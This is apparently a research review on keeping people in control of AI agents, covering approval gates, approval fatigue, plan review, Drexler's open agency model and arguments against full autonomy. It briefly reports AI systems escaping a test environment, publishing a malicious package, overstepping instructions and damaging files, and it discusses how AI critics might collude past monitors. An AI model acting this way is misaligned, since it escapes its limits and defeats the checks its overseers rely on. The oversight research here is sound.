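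To address this, Mylonas and colleagues plan to have the layer ask a clarifying question whenever a request involves sources that are easy to confuse. They also plan to compare people working with the dashboard alone and with the assistant, measuring their speed, their errors, and whether they notice when the assistant has used the wrong source.

### Why control rooms keep a person in charge

In control rooms, certified operators make the decisions about switching and other state-changing actions. Mylonas and colleagues give this as one reason for the approval rule. In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues, from a research institute of the grid company China Southern Power Grid, take a similar position on AI agents that assist with power-system research. They argue that agents should not set safety boundaries or make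 grid-operating decisions on their own, and should get more autonomy only if people can review the evidence and control how the agents use tools.

They also describe an error that none of the four rules would catch. A power-flow calculation gives the voltages and flows once a grid has settled, but it can't show whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance. The Greek digital twin models the settled state, so its outage simulation could be complete, approved and numerically correct, and an operator would still need to know that it doesn't show whether the grid would stay stable.

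Designs for nuclear control rooms also keep a person in charge. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that match written procedures to the controls on the screen, simulate the operator's mental workload, and estimate the risk of human error. At low risk, a safety gate may let the system help with navigating the screens. At high risk, the system can only make suggestions, and the operator must approve any action. This gate relies on estimates, some of them from a language model, whereas the Greek gate applies a fixed rule to each tool. Operators must also make a decision just when the system rates them as overloaded. The researchers tested the system on a reactor simulator with three graduate students (six in another passage), and reported results on workload and timing, but not on whether the gate prevented errors. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation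 Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025), a small language model has more direct control, but only in simulation. It writes control-rod movements, and brought reactor power to within 1% of the target in 92% of runs under normal conditions. The researchers regard it as a possible component within several layers of safeguards, not as a safety solution by itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

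Mylonas and colleagues' second reason for human authority is the EU AI Act, which imposes oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, says that the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system safely.

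Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An approval gate helps an operator overrule the assistant, but it doesn't ensure that the operator understands the output or avoids relying on it too much. The three incomplete proposals would have tested both abilities if a person had been deciding whether to approve them.

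The duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules for the group of high-risk systems that includes electricity supply will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030.

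It is also uncertain whether the duties would cover this assistant. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines count a system of this kind as high-risk only if the company using it has been designated a critical entity by its government. The system must also be a "safety component". The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes tools that serve only non-safety purposes such as user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

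The Greek assistant partly resembles two draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* that are classified differently. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. One that warns the control centre of a possible outage is not, because it only gives operators more information and never acts by itself. If regulators followed the second example, leaving decisions to a person would help exempt the assistant from the duty to provide human oversight. The Florence School of Regulation expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

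## A user study of people who correct an agent's plans and approve its steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave people the job of approving, which a program did in the tests of the power-grid assistant. In the study, 248 online participants ran everyday errands with a language-model assistant. The study varied whether participants could edit the assistant's plan and whether they could supervise its steps. LLM-Modulo partly inspired the design, but participants had to find for themselves the kind of fault that VAL found in Blocksworld.

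### Editing plans and supervising steps

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, and acted only in a simulation. It wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action with the details filled in, such as a currency purchase.

Participants who could edit the plan could rewrite, add or delete a step, or split one step into two. Participants who supervised the steps saw each proposed action before it ran and had three options:

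- "Proceed" ran the action as proposed.
- "Feedback" let them explain what was wrong, and the assistant then proposed a new action.
- "Specify Action" let them pick a different action from a list and fill in the details themselves.

Users could also give feedback after an action ran and have the assistant repeat the step. Supervising is the second degree on the scale of human control described earlier, and editing the plan is the third.

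Sixty-three people only watched, 64 supervised the agent's steps, 61 edited its plans, and 60 did both. Everyone did the same six tasks and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, and had chosen three tasks with a perfect initial plan and three with a flawed one. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskier, so the study can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

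### Where involvement helped and where it did harm

These are the shares of runs that ended with a correct result:

| Task | Rating of initial plan | Only watched | Supervised steps | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
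| Return flight | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, because involvement helped on some tasks and did harm on others.

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always left one out. Splitting the step fixed this. The people who only supervised couldn't add a step, so none of them got a correct result, even if they noticed the omission. Most of the people who could split the step didn't, although the tutorial had explained that each step allowed only one action.

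Supervising the steps helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was perfect, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and a supervisor could override that choice. Across the study, about a third of the runs with a perfect plan still ended with the wrong result, nearly always because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A person who approves only the plan can't catch these errors.

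Editing did the most harm on the alarm task. Among people who edited but didn't supervise, the plan's average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3, and success was 20 percentage points lower than among those who only watched. The plan was already perfect, like AMIE's best drafts, so editing couldn't improve it. But editing also slightly worsened the TV repair plan, which had flaws to fix. People who only edited had lower success than those who only watched on five of the six tasks, though only the difference on the alarm task was statistically significant.

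Editing the plan also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the execution increased effort. Participants who edited were less confident about the plan, and those who supervised were less confident about the execution. General trust in the assistant was about the same in all four groups.

### Plausible plans and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. It was clear in the currency task, where 89% of the people who only watched said they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, though it never did. One participant in the study commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

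Across all six tasks, this group trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the perfect ones 87% of the time, so their trust was almost unrelated to whether a plan was good. All the plans had the same tidy numbered structure and covered most of what the task required, which He and colleagues think made the flawed ones convincing.

However, their measure of "calibrated" trust has a weakness because the researchers asked about the outcome but scored the answers against the quality of the plan. The flawed plan for the credit-card payment still worked in 78% of unsupervised runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The perfect plan for the trip worked in only 6%, and participants could not have discovered that by reading the plan carefully.

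Seeing the result helped somewhat. After the run, the share of watchers who trusted the currency exchanges fell from 89% to 52%, but the assistant had already exchanged the money. People who reported more expertise with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether a result was correct.

A smaller study found that people can notice when a planner is often wrong. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. A classical planning program supplied only correct plans, while the researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong.

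| Planner | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Classical planner | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a chance to have the plan revised | 69% |

Before learning whether the plans were right, participants rated their trust in the classical planner at 5.7 out of 7 and in GPT-4o at 4.0. The explanations significantly improved their judgement but not their trust. The researchers had prepared these explanations, which included whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it, so the result doesn't show that a model's own explanations help. Participants still misjudged 12% of plans after being given the answer.

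Revising the plan tended to raise trust and lower accuracy, though neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may examine a plan less critically once the planner has revised it. The same model wrote both the original plan and the revision, so the revision could easily be wrong too.

### Approval fatigue among users of coding agents

Automation bias can affect how a person judges the first plan they see, while approval fatigue develops over time, as people who face many requests stop reading them.

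Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five out of six testers approved the command even early on.

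The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own systems. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic has an interest in the result because the article promotes an automatic replacement for these prompts.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. How often people switch the prompts off is more revealing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

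Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions supplied a correction or missing technical context. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions more often.

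Other data suggest that most people don't supervise agents closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, 30.8% of survey respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee described almost giving up on review under deadline pressure.

Even an attentive person may not have enough information to decide whether to approve a step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file named "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

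### Asking less often

One response to fatigue is to ask people only about the actions that matter. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews each potentially risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had faced.

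Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It did better when given only the user's messages and the proposed actions, without Claude's explanations, which again supports hiding the planner's justification from an evaluator.

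Anthropic says that auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make an agent safe, but points out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

People who see fewer prompts do not necessarily review the remaining ones more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to allow each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in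 advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, then the user if flagged | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user if "ask" | 10.9 | 40% |

Removing eight harmless prompts did not lead people to refuse more of the excessive actions. However, the whole study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for much fatigue. The people with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came up. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

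The study involved no real money or messages, and participants might have welcomed some of these actions. For example, at least 84% of the people in each group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. Yan also recruited some participants only for the group with rules, but the result was similar among participants assigned at random.

Choosing which requests to leave out also carries a risk. In a simulation of payments and other agent actions, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumed that each prompt made a person more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session. Actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 0.25 of this.

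### Showing better evidence

Another response is to make errors easier to see. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In one task, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

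The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but a better display could evidently increase people's confidence in an agent without making them much better at catching its errors.

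People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier round that compared three displays, people detected the smallest share of errors with the one that showed the process as a flowchart. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a related problem among 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They actively checked its work, but their checks could not reveal the hidden defect. A useful display would therefore have to show which check could prove the result wrong.

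### Reviewing plans instead of steps

A person can read one plan more easily than a hundred commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different, and a single command gives them little to disagree with.

Plan review can become a formality too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could undo the changes.

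Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which marks the assumptions and decisions in a coding agent's plan, lists testable requirements, and lets the user comment on each part. Sixteen developers used Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmarking program and the plan mode of Claude Code or Codex to plan another.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
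| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the program's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Participants' instructions that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the program. Agents then built all 32 planned features without supervision, and every one passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 versions built without a plan. Plan review therefore made no measurable difference to whether the programs met the basic requirements, and its benefit was in the extra things the developers asked for. However, the tests were not very demanding. One program passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the web and mobile interfaces.

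He and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of review. The agent would first carry out its plan in a simulation, and the person would review both the plan and the result before deciding where to intervene. This could have exposed both the missing currency exchange and the wrong itinerary, but it requires a way to simulate the agent's actions.

### When the agent has to ask the operator

An agent may also need facts that only the operator knows. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and can ask an operator for the missing facts before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

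A program calculates how much each missing fact matters. It scores every plan from 0 for the best possible to 1 for one that nobody could carry out, and defines the value of a fact as

value = minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Asking a question has no value if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In one task, the records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but the real deadline is 10:00. An agent needs to know this because it changes the best plan, whereas a similar new deadline for vehicle 2 leaves the best plan the same.

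When given all the facts, four recent models produced an unworkable first plan on 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for the missing facts, this rose to between 58% and 98%. One model asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered, but also 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol produced the best first plans and asked the most questions, but on a group of larger tasks it learned only 37% of the relevant facts despite asking about 11 questions per task.

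An agent that asks more questions therefore does not necessarily ask better ones. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Nineteen participants acted as operators in 79 sessions and could see the facts the agent lacked. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model playing the operator left it out in only 7% of replies, so tests with simulated users can make people seem more helpful than they are. The agent could still tell from a bare rejection that something was wrong. In the sessions with people, the share of unworkable plans fell from 33% at first to 8% after revision.

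The benchmark's rules probably make asking questions harder than it would be in a real job. Operators were supposed to answer only questions about a specific object, such as a particular vehicle, so an agent gained nothing by asking whether there was anything else it should know.

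## The open agency model: a proposal to keep planning, judging and acting apart

Most of the systems described so far divide work among models to get better results. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) argues for a similar division for the sake of safety. Drexler had in mind AI far more capable than people, which might plan and run projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. The post is a short proposal and reports no experiments.

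### One agent or an organization

Much of the writing on AI risk imagines a single powerful agent that has a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. Drexler calls this a "unitary agent". In an "open agency", separate systems do these jobs:

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, by default including a goal of gaining power | Arrive as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent, and possibly secret | Several models write rival plans, and independent critics help select one |
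| Actions | The agent acts, perhaps against opposition | Various specialized agents carry out small steps |
| Control | People face an agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors check results and guide changes to the plan |

If managers want to build a factory, several models might each write a plan. Other models check the plans for faults, such as a design that needs more electricity than the site can supply. The managers then choose one plan. One system orders steel within a fixed budget, while another compares deliveries with invoices and reports to the managers, who can change the plan.

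Drexler describes roles, and a model of any ability could fill any of them. A single agent may still be better for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving a car.

The 2023 post is vague about what people decide. One commenter assumed that people would rule on every decision, until another pointed out that AI models could do the evaluating. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) states more clearly that humans choose the plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to identify problems.

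### The argument in three premises

The case for safety can be set out like this:

1. No component needs lasting goals of its own. A planner answers a prompt, and an executor has a limited task with a deadline and a budget.
2. Rival proposals and independent critics expose bad plans.
3. Authority stays with people, who set the goals, choose the plan and can change it as results come in.

Keeping planning, judging and acting apart therefore lets people use very capable AI for large projects even if they can't fully trust any single component. Drexler claims that this makes imperfect safety techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic, not that it removes all danger.

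The third premise depends heavily on the second, because people who can't assess a plan by themselves need good advice to use their authority well.

### Do the components lack goals?

Drexler based the first premise on how language models worked in early 2023. They learned to predict text and produced varied outputs on request, most of which users discarded. He noted that even these models could play a character that behaves like an agent, sometimes a threatening one.

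Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, much more. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, whatever its engineers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

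Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of his essays. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed it favourably in *Import AI 441* (2026). Drexler accepts that training can teach goal-directed behaviour, and that a system with unlimited goals would probably seek resources and protect itself. But he argues that developers select models for how well they do tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival, and that a task with a deadline and a budget gives a system no reason to accumulate power.

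The incidents of 2026 show a gap in this answer. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while pursuing a narrow, temporary task, and it needed no lasting goal to do so. A deadline and a budget limit how long a system works and what it spends, but they don't rule out harmful methods. Builders also have to restrict which actions the system can take, as they do by giving the power-grid assistant a list of permitted tools.

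The organization as a whole may also acquire something like a goal. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* points out that corporations and ant colonies can be very hard to redirect, even though they have many separate parts. Another commenter sees strong pressure on components to obtain larger budgets. If a company keeps the planners whose plans its managers approve most often, it may end up with planners that are good at persuasion, even if none of them had persuasion as a goal.

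A third commenter expects pressure in the opposite direction, because deceptive answers leave a record and people will stop using a model they catch deceiving them. This pressure applies only to deceptions that people discover, so it depends on the critics finding them.

### Shared errors and collusion

Suppose five critics each have a 60% chance of noticing a flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. But models share many errors, as the experiments on judges showed. If the five together are only as likely to notice the flaw as two independent critics, the chance falls to 1 − 0.4², or 84%.

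More critics also raise more false alarms. If each of five independent critics wrongly objects to 10% of good plans, 41% of good plans will face at least one objection. Giving every critic a veto would therefore block many good plans. Without vetoes, someone has to decide which objections are right.

Shared errors need no coordination, but critics might also deliberately cover for a bad plan. Drexler's answer goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long technical report, and the 2025 essay reprints it. It lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, along with design choices that favour the harder ones:

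| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Use several competing systems to make proposals |
| A plot that survives defectors | A plot that one defector can ruin | Use varied critics, any of which can expose a deception |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposed objectives | Reward critics for finding faults in proposals |
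| Free communication | Few channels | Connect only components that need to exchange information |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions with little visibility | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Give each component only what its task requires |

Drexler argues that builders have practical reasons to make most of these choices anyway. This is plausible for critics, since a critic that finds no faults is useless, but less convincing for diversity and memory. In a follow-up on "role architectures", Drexler argues that language models can readily play diverse roles, but a builder can then save trouble by using one model for all of them, as Anthropic did with Claude in its software-building system. Memory is also useful on long projects, and it helped PentestGPT v2 most on networks.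 And because language models learn from much of the same public text, a component may still work out a fact that was withheld from it.

Critics doubt that such barriers would hold against systems much more intelligent than their designers. Systems that would all gain from cooperating might do so without exchanging messages, if each can predict what the others will do. Drexler counters that one defector can ruin a conspiracy, and that intentional diversity makes defectors more likely. No one can yet test this with systems that intelligent. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of collusion would not refute the argument. But a builder needs to know whether a particular arrangement is safe, and the list of conditions gives no threshold for judging this.

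In an exchange with Drexler, Soares argued that if the separate components are weak, they can't do the important work, but if one of them is capable enough to do it, the whole problem of making a powerful AI safe returns. Drexler avoids the first problem by allowing highly capable models in every role. This makes the second problem more pressing, because safety then depends almost entirely on the components' checks on one another.

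### Judging plans that people could not have made

A program such as VAL or a proof checker can verify an answer that no person could have found, but no such test exists for a plan to build a factory or develop a drug.

Drexler offers several reasons for confidence. Other components have to carry out the plan, so the planner must write it in a form they can interpret, and people can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Rival advisers point out the plan's weaknesses. The work proceeds in small steps, which gives people time to notice problems. Human institutions already work this way, and they have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything about a spacecraft.

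The comparison with institutions is helpful but incomplete. A manager who can't check an engineer's calculations can ask another engineer with separate training and a reputation to lose. A second language model may have neither, and it may miss the same errors as the first.

A readable plan can also leave out important information. The writer Gwern Branwen cites a warning that an AI's summary may omit a serious disadvantage or present the plan in the most attractive light. One commenter on Drexler's post therefore wants researchers to examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception while it writes a plan. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the most effective plan may be to let the AI act, since it is one of the most capable resources its owner has. In an open agency, people could refuse this proposal, but only if they noticed it in a long and otherwise sensible plan.

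The evidence on human reviewers is not encouraging, either for lay people judging plans for everyday errands or for physicians editing AMIE's drafts. But neither group had rival critics to advise them, so these results don't directly test Drexler's design.

Small steps help when people can spot a mistake early and still undo it. They help less with a fault in a factory's foundations, which may not show until the building is up.

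Another commenter questions how much control people get from choosing among proposals. Choosing one of *N* plans conveys at most log₂(*N*) bits of information about what a person wants. Someone who read four billion plans and chose one would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a single plan might contain thousands of bytes. The commenter suggests offering two plans at a time and using each preference to improve the next pair. Four billion plans would then provide two billion bits, one for each pair.

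The gap is much smaller with realistic numbers. A manager with time to read 16 plans conveys 4 bits by picking the best, or 8 bits by judging eight pairs. One written comment, such as "keep the trucks away from the school", can convey more than either. Drexler's design allows for such comments, because people supply the goals and can have plans revised. The objection is still right that selection alone is a weak form of control, and that people need time to explain what is wrong with a plan.

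### The case for tool AI

Even if the design is safe, people may not use it. Whether they would is a question older than language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized an institute that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His second objection was that the institute assumed such AI would be an agent, when it might be a tool like Google Maps.

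Google Maps scores several routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as a single step in a program. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out.

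Karnofsky considered three objections. The first was that an AI able to improve itself would become an agent, but a tool could also go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop. The second was that a tool would have to act to collect data, but it could suggest what to collect and let people decide. The third was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would ignore safety theories too, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That may be true of reckless people, but it doesn't help if ordinary customers prefer agents.

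The institute admitted that it had not yet answered the point about tools clearly in writing.

### Why users might prefer agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs for two reasons. The first is economic. People would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions, and a human who has to approve every action slows the system down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, making the program infinitely fast would only double the overall speed.

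The pressure to remove the human reviewer grows as models get faster. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which models use 90 and a reviewer uses 10. Removing the reviewer saves 10% of the time. If the models become ten times faster, the job takes 19 minutes, and removing the reviewer saves 53%.

Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go, and became superhuman only after it learned from playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do and sometimes more, because it can always choose not to act.

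The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges. It also compares only how well agents and tools can perform. A customer has to consider losses too, because an agent that can do everything a tool can may also send a refund to the wrong account. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields. Physicians remain involved in AMIE for similar reasons.

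Karnofsky later moved some way towards this view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He thought it more likely than before that tools would prove infeasible, but did not rule them out.

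In 2023, commenters on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* were still divided over who had been right. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models were much more general than the tool camp had expected but "extremely non-agentic". Another saw a clear trend towards agents and promised to admit a mistake if leading systems were still essentially autocomplete five years later. Gwern turned out to be right about the direction, at least in software. By 2026, Claude models were working for more than a day without a human turn, and the maintainers of PentestGPT had removed its human relay.

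### Can an open agency compete?

Drexler's proposal includes agents that act, so it isn't quite tool AI, and Gwern's argument applies mainly to the step where people choose. How much that step slows the work varies by project. If managers spend one week choosing a plan for a factory that takes two years to build, their choice takes about 1% of the total time. If everything else became ten times faster, it would still take only about 9%. An open agency wouldn't suit a trading program, but the factory example supports Drexler's view that it best suits long projects that combine many skills.

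Drexler also argues that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have drawbacks and only seem simpler. A commenter replies that a closer look might show the reverse. So far the evidence is mixed. The simplification was real in two cases. Anthropic could drop the sprints from its software-building system once it had a better model, and PentestGPT's three modules eventually gave it no advantage over a plain agent. But these jobs took only hours, and Anthropic kept a separate evaluator.

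Running many models is also expensive. One commenter guesses that the design would need 10 to 20 times as much computing as a single model, and expects companies to pay for it where they are liable for harm. If so, adoption of the open agency model could depend more on liability law than on its technical merits, because companies would have reason to choose a cheaper agent when someone else bears the harm.

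Some people will build dangerous agents regardless, and another commenter doubts that a slow organization could defeat them. Drexler agrees that safe design isn't enough, because the people who deploy AI may be incompetent or malicious. He proposes using AI to build strong defences in advance. *LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the related worry that planning tools that are harmless by themselves could make later agents more dangerous, since those agents could use them from the start. An open agency's planners would be very good tools of this kind.

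*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a largely sympathetic guide, lists questions that Drexler leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

### Arguments against full autonomy

Drexler proposes a safer way to organize AI, while other researchers want to rule some systems out. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels:

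| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions are available |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

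Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, products, industry surveys and news reports. They identified the values at stake, such as accuracy, safety and privacy, and considered how each changes from level to level. They conclude that risks grow as users give up control. At the third level, a model's error can lead it to choose the wrong tool. At the fourth, one error leads to others, and at the fifth, nothing limits the outcome. If people also trust the system too much, the harm can spread. An outsider could hijack an agent to steal private information, then use that information to damage the victim's finances or reputation.

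Mitchell and colleagues reason about the harm possible at each level of autonomy but do not measure how often it occurs. They acknowledge that some benefits, including helpfulness to users, also grow with autonomy. Their case depends on the judgement that systems with some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Feng and colleagues cite the paper and add harms that develop slowly, such as people losing skills and the habit of critical thinking.

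The paper defines the top level of autonomy in two conflicting ways. According to the table, a model that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include the generator in Anthropic's software-building system and most coding agents. The text defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent in a sealed environment is not fully autonomous, because the harness still limits what its code can reach. The second definition is more useful because a builder can use it to decide what to control.

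Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, draw on this analysis but define the limit differently. They use an older three-level scale, on which a system pursues objectives that people set, adapts to changes around it, or develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and lacks "responsible human oversight". A coding agent that runs its own programs all night to finish an assigned task would therefore not count as fully autonomous. They also argue that their position should hold indefinitely, because they expect some of the risks to remain however good the technology becomes.

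Adewumi and colleagues answer six counterarguments to their position and cite earlier work that supports full autonomy. Liu and colleagues (2023) favour AI that learns and adapts without people, though they accept that it might reach its performance targets through wrong decisions. Riesen (2022) makes a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws these are or how anyone could confirm that a weapon obeys them.

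Another argument for autonomy is that people can make a good system worse. Gwern points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and that by about 2007, in chess matches between teams that each paired a person with a computer, teams increasingly lost because of the person's mistakes. But accident statistics leave out the flights that pilots saved. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed aim, so a player loses nothing by letting the computer choose every move. In a dispute about where to build a factory, people may not agree on the aim, and a more accurate planner can't settle that disagreement.

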